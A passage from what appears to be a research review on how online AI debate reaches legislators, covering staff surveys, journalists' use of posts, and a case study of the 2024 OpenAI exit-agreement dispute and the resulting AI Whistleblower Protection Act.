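Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in December 2021 as a follow-up to an earlier email experiment. They invited 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. Respondents ranked seven sources by how important it was to listen to them on AI. The list, which did not include social media, consisted of private companies, academics and think tanks, advocacy groups, members of the public, the federal government, international bodies and the media.

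Republicans ranked companies far higher than Democrats did and gave somewhat more weight to members of the public, while Democrats gave more weight to academics in general. But on the ethical and social effects of AI, both parties ranked academics second on average. The legislators also agreed about the problem more than Schiff's null result might suggest. Asked to choose, 73% said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and the risks manageable, and 65% wanted to start regulating at once. The response rate was about 2%, so the legislators who replied may have been unusually interested in AI.

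Jacobson and colleagues also followed four AI laws through three state legislatures to find what made a new issue partisan. They identify four triggers: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area it gets attached to.

An Idaho bill from 2019 is an example of the first of these. It covered software that estimates whether a defendant can safely be released before trial, and it originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents said that racial bias in these tools was speculative. The Republican sponsor then argued that the real problem was secrecy, because nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed the bias requirement, kept the public's right to inspect the tools, and passed the bill unanimously. In Colorado in 2021, a bill on discrimination by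 insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for exemptions, and a dozen civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. A year later the same legislature restricted facial recognition with some Republican support. Six academics testified, all for the bill, and the industry sent two witnesses.

The most effective advocate in the Idaho case was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, who lose business when courts release defendants without bail. Its director helped draft and amend the bill. An old industry protecting its income therefore had a large influence on one of the earliest state laws on AI, and a study of tweets could not have detected that influence.

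Jacobson and colleagues did not examine online posts, and they studied only bills that passed, so they cannot say how often partisan conflict stopped a bill. Their results still suggest which posts are likely to be useful. A thread showing that nobody can inspect a company's system gives both parties something to support, while one about racial bias in the same system is likely to divide them, even if it spreads widely.

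The pattern is similar in Sweden, where academics are even more prominent. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. Most of the politicians' pieces did not make risk part of their argument, and none dealt with long-term risks such as human extinction. Academics wrote most of the pieces that dealt with long-term risks, including four by one mathematician, but academic computer scientists wrote none.

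Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite is leading the debate. They use "leading" to mean writing more articles, a looser sense than in Schiff's study, where it meant moving first. Opinion editors are more likely to accept articles by professors, and Swedish politicians may have had little to say because the EU was writing the law. The sample is small and includes no social media or record of what the Swedish parliament did afterwards. The study does show that politicians can be nearly absent from the early debate about a technology, which leaves room for others to decide what the debate is about.

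### Official attention to AI since 2022

Governments now pay far more attention to AI than they did at the end of the period Schiff studied. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5 AI-related witnesses at US congressional hearings in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Industry supplied 37% of the 2025 witnesses, more than any other group, while academia's share had fallen to 15%. State legislatures passed fewer than 10 AI-related laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, including 20 in California. The United States passed 25 national AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, the most of any G20 country.

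These counts of activity give equal weight to a narrow law on deepfakes and a broad one on AI companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in February that Congress had still not passed major AI legislation, even as a growing number of Democrats made AI regulation central to their election campaigns.

Parliaments elsewhere are also talking about AI more, but it remains a small subject. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments. Speeches that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06% of the total in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The share of those speeches that dealt with jobs and work rose from 18% to 34%. Of the responses that speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55% were for investment and faster adoption, 22% for regulation or restriction, 21% for training and 2% for compensating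 people who lose out.

Party explains much of the difference. Among speeches that took a view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to workers, while conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right spoke of opportunity in at least 80% of theirs. Governing parties were also more optimistic than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for ideology. If posts about an AI company affect what legislators say, the effect probably depends on the legislator's party and whether it is in government.

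Competition has become a more prominent frame since 2019, at least in Washington. It was the rarest of Schiff's three frames, though it was growing in Congress. In April 2026, Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) described the race with China as a favourite refrain of both parties, which used it to justify very different policies. A politician's use of the frame is therefore a poor guide to the policies they support. A Utah Republican worried that the phrase had become commonplace and was losing its force.

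The economic side of AI still dominates official writing in the states. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read all 18 reports that state AI committees had published and found that they stressed benefits more than risks, and tended to discuss risks briefly and in little detail. That fits Schiff's finding that innovation is the frame on which politicians and the public move together, but the committees may instead have been listening to industry, or writing for governors who wanted jobs.

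### The missing study

No published study appears to repeat Schiff's test on data from after 2022. Everything known about official attention since then comes from counts of hearings, laws and speeches, and none of these counts is paired with a matching series of online posts.

Reporters have offered explanations for the growth. Mollenkamp, in *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, writes that growing public anxiety about AI has prompted rival Democratic proposals, from cautious bipartisan drafts to sweeping regulation. According to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*, taking up AI also helps legislators gain standing with voters and within their party. Both explanations are probably true, but they are hard to separate because an ambitious legislator picks the issue that people are anxious about. Neither article distinguishes anxiety expressed online from anxiety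 expressed in polls or at town halls.

Much of what a new test would need already exists. Melnyk, Dolny and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media*, collected 1.68 million tweets by US senators and had experts label about 4,000 of them as describing a problem, a solution or neither, to train software to sort the rest. The problem and solution labels correspond to two of Kingdon's streams. Researchers could apply them to AI to test whether public posts draw senators' attention to a problem or to a particular remedy, which they cannot do with Schiff's frames. Irani, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates*, built software that compares arguments in congressional hearings with arguments on Reddit. They tried it on abortion and genetically modified organisms, and studied how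 the two kinds of debate unfold, not whether one affects the other.

In a repeat of the study, the public's posts would be harder to measure. Researchers would need to find posts by subject, such as a company, model or incident, instead of by hashtag. They would also need daily data, and they would have to separate AI researchers and engineers from marketers and everyone else, because an average over all of them could hide any influence held by only a few hundred people.

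## What officials and their staff read

Counts of tweets can show that members of Congress took up a subject after the public did, but not whether anyone in their offices saw the public's posts. Offices have procedures for handling what people send them, but a thread about an AI company usually isn't sent to anyone in Congress. It is more likely to reach an office because a member or aide sees it on X or reads about it in the news. Most surveys of congressional staff cover messages from constituents, so they are a poor guide to what happens to such a thread.

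### Comments on an office's own posts

The Congressional Management Foundation's *#SocialCongress 2015* (2015) draws on 116 responses from congressional staff in the summer of 2014. Among respondents, 35% said fewer than 10 similar comments on a social-media post were enough to get their office's attention, and 45% said it took between 10 and 30.

These were comments on the office's own posts. An aide who has just published the member's statement on data centres will probably look at the replies, and 20 people making the same complaint will stand out. Staff said they were less likely to look at the replies as time passed. If the same 20 people complain under an engineer's post or on Hacker News, the aide gets no notification.

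The question also measured only attention. Many respondents said that constituents' posts would have "some" influence on an undecided member, but only 36% agreed that most posts contained enough information to show whether the writer was a constituent. This is a particular problem for the technical community, because many of its members use pseudonyms and an office in Ohio has little reason to count posts from an engineer in San Francisco.

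Later surveys covered different questions, so they cannot show whether the threshold has moved. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024), for example, surveyed 138 senior aides about civility and how well Congress functions. In the Public Affairs Council's *Surround Sound* (2019), 68% of 87 congressional staff said they spent at least half an hour a day on Twitter. They rated constituents' social-media posts lowest of 13 kinds of communication for influence on a member's position, but 57% still called such posts influential, compared with 83% for constituents' visits to Washington. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about 10 points, so posts were clearly behind visits but could not be distinguished from policy advertising, at 58%.

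House offices had a similar view of Twitter around then. The Congressional Institute found that 92% of offices used it to communicate with constituents, while 8% considered it their most important channel. Staff doubted that the people they reached there were representative of the district and worried about "preaching to the choir".

Officials and their staff still distrust social media. HillFaith's *85 Percent of Hill Aides View Social Media as ‘Net Negative’* (2025) takes its figure from an anonymous poll of congressional aides. Beecher Local's *Washington insiders* (2026) reports a survey of 400 policymakers, advocates and other political professionals, in which 53% thought social media had overtaken traditional media in shaping politics and policy, but only 9% trusted it most. One of the two firms behind the survey, DCI, sells communications advice, and respondents were judging influence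 on Washington in general, not on themselves. The two answers are compatible, since an official who distrusts X may still react to a post there if she expects reporters and colleagues to have seen it.

### From the inbox to the member

Congressional offices track the messages people send them more systematically than they track social media. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) interviewed 18 chiefs of staff and legislative directors. These aides' offices generally logged every phone call, email, letter and fax in a database, grouped them by issue, and counted how many people were for and against a bill. Staff met weekly with the member to go over the issues that had brought in the most messages, which helped decide what the office would work on. They often included the counts in their advice on how to vote. Only some offices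 also monitored constituents' comments on social media.

A constituent's message loses most of its content before it reaches a member of Congress. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* describes a survey of staff from 26 offices, who logged contacts with short labels such as "Pro/Con H.R. X" (H.R. X stands for a House bill's number). If an engineer emails three pages explaining that a bill's definition of an AI developer would exempt the largest companies, a junior aide might log it as "con" and send a standard letter of thanks. The member may then hear that 212 people oppose the bill, without learning that one of them found a mistake in it.

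Junior staff told LegBranch's researcher that most digital messages were uninformed, came too late, or had nothing to do with what the member was working on. They therefore had little reason to pass them to the policy staff. The researcher concluded that constituents' messages rarely influence policy, which seems to conflict with what chiefs of staff told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues. Chiefs of staff have a motive to say that voters matter, and junior aides may not know what happens to a count of messages after they hand it over. Abernathy, in *Managing constituent correspondence*, notes that other research has found effects on representatives' behaviour, and argues that what an office learns depends on how it organises its messages. A member can learn from a count that an issue is getting heated without learning what a bill should say.

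Congress receives so many messages that some of what people say is inevitably lost. Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year. That is about 150,000 for each member, or 600 every working day, and a House office has at most 18 full-time permanent staff. Few people say they contact Congress through social media. *Constituent Engagement Survey Results* (Moses, Neblo and Minozzi, 2025) reports a 2025 survey of 1,001 adults in which 22% said they had contacted a member of Congress in the past year or had tried to. Half of that group had sent an email and a quarter had used social media, so about 5% of all adults surveyed had used social media to contact a member or try to. The true figure is probably lower because people overstate their civic activity.

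### How staff and officials weigh messages

Posting a comment takes less effort than visiting an office, so officials may infer that commenters care less. Chen, Lee and Marble (2018), in *How Policymakers Evaluate Online versus Offline Constituent Messages*, tested this with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge invented cases whose features vary at random so that the effect of each can be estimated separately. Officials rated social-media messages as much less informative and less influential than identical messages delivered in person. The researchers estimated that 47 constituents would have to send a message online for it to have as much influence as one constituent delivering it face to face.

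The respondents were local policymakers, so 47 isn't a reliable figure for Congress. Unlike a senator, a town councillor can meet a large share of the people who care about an issue. The result also concerns constituents, whose votes an official needs. Chen and colleagues did not test how much weight officials give to posts by a well-known AI researcher who lives outside their district. Officials might value his expertise more than a voter's comment, or ignore him because he can't vote for them.

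Staff also misjudge how well the voters they hear from represent the constituency. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked senior aides what percentage of people in their member's district or state supported each of five policies, then compared the guesses with estimates from large opinion surveys. They received 101 responses from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. The errors were large. Support for background checks on gun sales ranged from 73% to 95% across constituencies, and 91% of the aides underestimated it. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, the health-care law passed under President Obama, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

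Aides who expected a close election guessed no better. Aides guessed worse if their own opinions differed from their constituents', or if they had more contact with business and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership ones. These are correlations, but two experiments within the survey support the finding about interest groups. In one, aides were more likely to regard letters as representative of their constituents when they came from businesses than when they came from ordinary constituents.

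The other was a list experiment, a way to get honest answers to an awkward question. Half of the respondents see a list of statements and say only how many apply to them, and the other half see the same list plus one sensitive statement. The difference between the two averages gives the share to whom the sensitive statement applies. By this method, about 45% of aides had changed their opinion about legislation after a group donated to their member's campaign, but the margin of error is wide because there were only about 100 respondents.

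None of the five policies concerned AI. If the same pattern holds for AI, an aide who reads AI researchers on X every evening may think that voters share the researchers' worries, while one who talks mostly to technology companies may think that voters do not.

### Whom members follow on X

The public can see which accounts a member of Congress follows, so researchers do not have to rely on what staff remember. *Influencing the 119th Congress*, by the public-relations firm Rational 360, counts how many members of the Congress elected in 2024 follow each account. Among members' personal accounts, the news outlet *Politico* had the most followers, with 247, followed by *The Hill* with 232, Barack Obama with 224 and Donald Trump with 222. The rest of the top 12 were news outlets, politicians, the Republican Party and a congressional reporter.

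No AI researcher appears in any of the top lists. This is stronger evidence that few Republicans follow AI researchers than that few Democrats do, because the firm also ranked people from outside politics, and an account needed only nine Republican followers to make that list. Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, made it with 23. An AI researcher with ten Republican followers should have made it too, unless the firm had classed them as a "policy influencer", where the lowest score was 54. A researcher with a dozen Democratic followers would not have made the lists, since the cut-off for Democrats was about 32.

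Elon Musk, who owns X and has an AI company, is the only prominent person in AI near the top. Among Republican members' personal accounts, 101 follow him, up from 65 in the previous Congress.

The count has errors. The main slides give the maximum score as 487, but the appendix gives it as 535, the full membership of Congress, so *Politico*'s 247 followers are either 51% or 46% of Congress. Following an account is also weak evidence of reading it. A member may follow thousands of accounts and look at few of them, or an aide may run the member's account. X's "For You" feed also shows users posts from people they don't follow, so a senator can see a thread by an unknown engineer that isn't reflected in the count.

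### Technical forums and AI newsletters

Direct evidence that legislators read technical debate is scarce. The clearest case is Senator Ted Cruz's remark that he read all of an AI researcher's resignation thread in September 2026. The thread was already national news, so his remark doesn't show that he follows such debate from week to week.

X is also the easiest platform to document because the surveys cover it. The Public Affairs Council asked staff about their members' personal use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, LinkedIn, YouTube and Snapchat, but not Reddit, Hacker News or LessWrong. The idea that congressional staff read these forums rests on the plausible assumption that young aides who work on AI read what other people interested in AI read. These surveys are all American, so they don't show what officials in London or Brussels read.

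There is better evidence that Washington insiders read newsletters, though not newsletters about AI. Avoq (2024), a public affairs firm, found that 65% of the insiders it surveyed read email newsletters every day, and that their reliance on X had been falling for five years. Avoq (2026) found that Republican insiders used newsletters much more than other news sources, while insiders who identified with Trump's MAGA movement favoured X and web searches. The most followed commentators were the columnist Ezra Klein among Democrats, the congressional reporter Jake Sherman among Republicans, and Musk among MAGA insiders. Klein has written about AI, but Sherman's newsletter mostly covers Congress.

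Aides who have to learn about AI quickly seem to do so by asking people. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes staff who come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. His organisation trains some of them, and briefings by AI companies fill much of the remaining knowledge gap. These aides may well look at X too, but they need someone to tell them who is right when engineers there disagree.

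### AI tools that sort messages and posts

Staff have begun using chatbots for some of this reading. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* describes aides using them to sort constituents' mail, write speeches and prepare questions for hearings. House guidance forbids staff to put constituents' personal information into a chatbot, so it is hard to use one on mail without breaking the rules. Most of the staff the newspaper interviewed said they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking them. It is therefore unclear how many offices sort mail this way.

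Senate staff can automate less of their work. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (2026) reports that they are allowed to use three chat programs, but none that can open Senate email or shared folders on its own. An aide who wants a summary has to supply the text herself, so she chooses what gets summarized.

Noveck's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* recommends using AI to remove duplicate messages, group the rest by theme and pick out those that offer evidence. This could change which messages matter. Suppose an office receives 4,000 copies of a campaign's form email against an AI bill and 60 opposing emails that people wrote themselves, including the engineer's three pages about the definition. A database would count 4,060 messages against the bill. After the software removes duplicates, 61 messages remain, and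 only one of them represents the campaign's 4,000 supporters. The grouping helps the engineer if the summary lists his point separately, but hurts him if the software puts it under "concerns about scope".

Either result depends on choices that constituents cannot see, such as how many themes the software looks for. An office would lose less information if it kept the original count next to the summary. In a similar system at Brazil's Senate, staff decide which citizen questions to pass to a committee's chair, and AI tools are beginning to help with the sorting. Citizens submitted 69,000 questions for 440 hearings in 2024, and Noveck says senators responded to about 90% of the questions. These are much easier to use than a stream of posts because citizens were invited to ask about a particular hearing.

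Staff can also use software to go through posts that nobody sent to their office. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes a program called Caucus Pulse, which an aide to House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries built largely with Anthropic's Claude. It processed 114,647 posts on X over about six weeks and drafted lines for Jeffries to use. In September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI, the program recommended hearings and oversight "rather than a bill". It also suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing the researcher's concerns, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats.

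The posts came from hundreds of accounts, mostly those of House members and journalists, so the program would pick up an argument among AI researchers mainly when a politician or reporter posted about it, no matter how many engineers had joined in. Jeffries's office said he had not known about the program and had never used its material.

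## How technical discussion reaches government through other people

Few officials seem to follow AI researchers on X, so most technical arguments about AI companies reach government through reporters, advocates and people who take government jobs. The best-documented case is a dispute over the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign, which became public in May 2024. Members of Congress wrote to the company about it, and the footnotes in their letters cite mostly press reports and very few social-media posts.

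### How reporters use posts

A reporter can treat a post as evidence of what people think or as a tip to follow up. McGregor (2019), in *Watching the Democratic debate tonight*, studied the first use. She analysed 385 news stories about the 2016 US presidential election that used social media to report public opinion, and interviewed 18 journalists who had written such stories. Nearly three-quarters of the stories used posts or platform statistics to show which candidate was ahead or behind. She picked only stories that drew on social media, so her figures don't show how common the practice was.

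Many of the journalists McGregor interviewed for *Social Media as Public Opinion* told her that they began with a theory for a story and then looked for posts to illustrate it. They found these posts in their own timelines, although other research shows that journalists mostly follow other journalists. They also used Dataminr, a service that flags posts that are getting attention, and several used it to help decide what to cover. Some worried that they relied too much on both their timelines and Dataminr. A reporter who suspects that engineers are turning against an AI company can find a dozen posts supporting that idea in a few minutes. An aide who reads the resulting article cannot tell how many posts pointed the other way.

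Tweets seem to influence journalists' estimates of public opinion even when the journalists know that tweets are poor evidence. *From the Streets to the Tweets* (Beckers and Strikovic, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 143 political journalists in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The journalists considered opinion polls more representative than references to opinion on Twitter, but a selection of citizens' tweets influenced their own estimates of public opinion more than any other kind of evidence. The effect was strongest for soft news, so it may be weaker for a story about a bill.

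Reporters also differ in how seriously they take a post as a tip. *Twitter's Influence on News Judgment*, an experiment with 212 working US journalists, found that those who used Twitter less for work discounted news they saw there, and so may have dismissed information that many of their colleagues considered newsworthy. Whether a thread about an AI company becomes a story probably depends in part on which reporter sees it first. A very large audience can also make a post newsworthy, as when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher's resignation post had passed 115 million views.

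Politicians use the same route in the other direction. *Politicians and the Policy Agenda* compared tweets by members of Congress with *New York Times* articles on the main policy issues of 2013. The two matched, particularly on the economy, immigration, health care and marginalised groups, which the paper attributes to Twitter giving members another way to pass information to journalists. The match doesn't show whether members or the newspaper took up these issues first. Schiff found that *Times* coverage predicted slightly more congressional tweets about AI, but this finding is similarly limited because it doesn't trace any one story from its source to an official. The OpenAI dispute can be traced that way.

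### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. He posted that he had quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. On LessWrong, a user called simeon_c suggested that people who fund AI safety work should compensate him for what he had probably lost by refusing to sign a nondisclosure agreement when he left.

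Kokotajlo replied that he had taken on no new obligations when he left but was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. He estimated that the equity he had given up would have been about 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he had wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI but did not yet know what he would want to say, and that he was "a bit scared of media attention".

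Other users tried to work out what had happened. One supposed that he had lost only unvested equity, the part an employee has not yet earned, which people normally lose when they quit. Another guessed, correctly but without confidence, that OpenAI made departing staff sign an agreement before they could cash out equity they had already earned. The agreement forbade any mention of itself, so outsiders had no document to check the guess against.

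The press took up the subject in mid-May. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, on Monday the 13th. That week Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike's first message was "I resigned", and users of X spent several days speculating about why he and other former employees said so little. On Friday the 17th, Leike explained his resignation in a thread, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

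The same day, Piper (2024) reported the main reason for the silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, an article for the news site Vox. She had seen OpenAI's exit agreement, which forbade former employees for life from criticising the company or even admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement was her main evidence, and she did not get it from a post. But online speculation had raised the question her article answered, and through Kokotajlo's public statements she could name someone who had refused the terms and expected to lose equity as a result.

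OpenAI quickly told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change of policy. On the Saturday, the chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged on X that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it and was embarrassed. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a LessWrong post that its author kept updating during these days, immediately questioned that account. According to Gizmodo, Vox obtained hundreds of leaked documents the following Wednesday, which showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. By the end of that week, OpenAI had told former employees that it would release them from the ban on criticism.

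The company had therefore backed down about two months before any senator wrote to it. In the meantime, employees gave the press more material. On 4 June, a group of current and former staff published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements were illegal. *The Washington Post* reported the complaint, along with claims that the company had rushed the safety tests for GPT-4o.

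### What the members of Congress cited

In the first letter, dated 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman 12 questions, two of them about exit agreements (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent bans on criticism, and to commit to dropping other terms that could punish people who spoke out, such as barring them from selling their shares. They referred to "recent reports" and cited five articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Vox, but no social-media posts. For the question about bans on criticism, they cited Vox's report on the leaked documents.

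Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, relied on the SEC complaint, the open letter and *The Washington Post* in his letter of 1 August (Grassley, 2024). He also said he had objected to agreements of this kind for over a decade, citing his 2014 news release and two 2017 letters to federal officials. His staff had asked OpenAI for records on 19 July, three days before the other senators' letter. The dispute gave him a new example of a problem he already cared about but did not change his position.

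Only Warren and Trahan (2024) cited posts directly. In a letter dated 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, quoted Leike's remark about "shiny products" from his thread on X and cited a post by Altman. These were among several dozen sources, most of them newspaper articles. The letter also quoted Piper's description of the lifelong ban word for word. Warren and Trahan too had a long-standing interest, and had already introduced whistleblower bills on other subjects.

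Kokotajlo's words probably reached Warren and Trahan indirectly. They wrote that the people behind the open letter had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", which is very close to what he had posted about his own resignation in April. Their footnote cites *The New York Times*, and they attribute his reason for leaving to the whole group.

A more technical point reached senators with some of its detail missing. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over the next four years. Leike complained in his thread that the team had struggled to get enough computing power, and TechCrunch reported that the company had often refused its requests. One LessWrong user commented that the typical policymaker had probably never heard of the team's work. Yet the five senators' first question in July 2024 was whether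 OpenAI would honour its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research, which left out the July 2023 cutoff and the four-year period.

That is a much larger promise than the one OpenAI had made. If, hypothetically, the company's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the total by the end. People who follow the company had pointed out in May that the promise might amount to very little by 2027. The senators included the broader complaint about broken promises in their letter, but not this point.

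On 31 July, OpenAI wrote to Schatz's group of five senators that it had voided the bans on criticism for all current and former employees, and had told those employees so in May and again in July. The letter mostly confirmed what the company had already announced under pressure from its employees and the press, but a promise to senators is harder for a company to go back on than an internal memo.

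### From a complaint to a bill

Advocates had to turn the dispute into something Congress could pass, and the employees' open letter did much to achieve this. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the letter's central argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the risks that worried the 13 signatories were not yet illegal. Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had complained in his posts about one company and its paperwork. The letter presented the problem as a gap in the law that legislators could close.

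Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. Senator Coons's office said the bill would address AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements (*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would also stop companies from using contracts to take these rights away.

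Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the dispute over OpenAI's paperwork helped convince lawmakers that they needed such a law. The dates and the wording of the bill fit that account. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, and support the bill, so they have some interest in crediting public outrage with reform. They point out that federal employees already have a similar protection for reporting "substantial and specific" dangers. Grassley cited the open letter in 2024, but his staff could also have taken the idea from existing law. The dispute probably explains why there is a bill specifically about AI better than it explains what the bill says.

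The online debate got whistleblowing onto the agenda, but the bill would not protect the posts that helped to start the dispute. It covers disclosures to government officials or within the company. According to Bullock and Arnold, it leaves out disclosures to the media and watchdog groups, and probably reports of highly speculative future harms. An employee could rely on the Act when taking concerns to a federal agency but not when posting the same concerns on LessWrong.

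Advocates also know which officials can move a bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in support of the bill. He chairs the committee on health, education, labour and pensions, which has jurisdiction over it. A thread about OpenAI might have reached millions of people without any of them learning that Cassidy was the senator to persuade. Grassley, the bill's sponsor and chair of the Judiciary Committee, then publicised the groups' letter as evidence of growing support, so he and the advocates helped each other.

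Some groups used the case to argue for much more regulation. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for safety laws, praised Schatz and the other senators for their letter. Its director said the affair showed that voluntary promises by AI companies were not enough and that Congress should pass comprehensive legislation. Whistleblower protection attracted wider support, partly because it requires little of companies. The sponsors of the House version included Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also led the push for a proposal to override state AI laws, so his support for the whistleblower bill does not show that the dispute made him favour regulating AI companies more generally.

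Advocates were still using the case in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues opened their argument for a stronger bill with Kokotajlo's choice between nearly $2 million in equity and his freedom to speak. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, a procedure that skips a vote but fails if a single senator objects. By November, two and a half years after the first reports, the dispute had led to letters, a company's change of policy and a bill with supporters in both parties, but the bill was still pending and there was no federal law.

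### What gets a legislator's attention

A single case cannot show how much difference an advocate's message makes, because nobody knows what the same officials would have done without it. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested this with a field experiment, in which people are randomly assigned to receive different messages in the course of their normal work. In late 2021, they worked with a leading AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Jacobson and colleagues later followed up this experiment with their survey.

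The researchers wrote six versions of the email, which combined three kinds of content with two issue frames:

- The content was a story about AI, expert information with fact sheets, or, for the control group, basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.
- The frame was either economic and technological competition or the social and ethical effects of AI.

One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China. Every email also invited the office to a webinar for state legislators in December 2021. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to further material, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

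Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so a hypothetical 10% engagement rate would rise to 12.8% with expert information and 13.4% with stories. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. This surprised them, because governments usually assume that legislators mainly need expertise on a subject as technical as AI.

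The control email was a weak comparison because it linked to an organisation's home page, which gives a busy aide less reason to click than a fact sheet or an account of a wrongful arrest. The results therefore show that an email about AI does better than one that only introduces its sender. They are weaker evidence of how useful the stories or facts were once someone had opened them.

Schiff and Schiff found that the two frames did equally well regardless of the legislator's party. In Schiff's study of tweets, by contrast, public attention predicted what Congress wrote about AI and innovation but not about AI and ethics. The results may differ because clicking a link about wrongful arrests is private, while tweeting about them takes a public position. The experiment also covered state offices rather than Congress, and Schiff's estimate for ethics was too imprecise to rule out an effect.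 Together, the studies suggest that legislators will look at ethical arguments sent to them, whether or not they repeat them.

Offices engaged more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The engagement from states without AI laws is encouraging for advocates, but the lower engagement from legislatures with fewer staff is a problem, because those legislatures may most need outside information.

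Schiff and Schiff measured clicks, not whether anyone sponsored a bill, changed their mind or voted differently afterwards. Their emails also came from an established organisation and offered a webinar, so an engineer who emails the same story from a personal account might do much worse. The experiment does suggest that advocates can make good use of the new stories about AI products that appear in online debate every day. An advocate who passes on an account of one user's bad experience will probably get as many clicks as one who sends a fact sheet. That is a reason to check the stories first, since legislators may be no better than reporters at discounting a vivid but unusual example.

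### Public debate or a small network

Many of the people who carried the OpenAI dispute into government already had connections to one another. Piper had interviewed two of OpenAI's founders in 2019, and her section of Vox had put Leike on its list of notable people the year before he resigned. She wrote of "those of us who care deeply about ensuring that AI really does go well". A LessWrong user thought Gwern, a well-known writer on AI, had known about the exit agreements for some time. Cullen O'Keefe had left his policy job at OpenAI a month before the story broke to become research director of the Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock and Arnold later argued for the whistleblower bill.

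These people could have done much of this in private. Piper had sources inside the company and a copy of the agreement, and the whistleblowers went to the SEC themselves. Leike's thread carried weight because he had just led one of OpenAI's main safety teams. A senator's staff would have had little reason to quote the same complaint from an unknown engineer. Reporters' habits also favour insiders, because reporters who find posts in their own timelines mostly see people they already follow.

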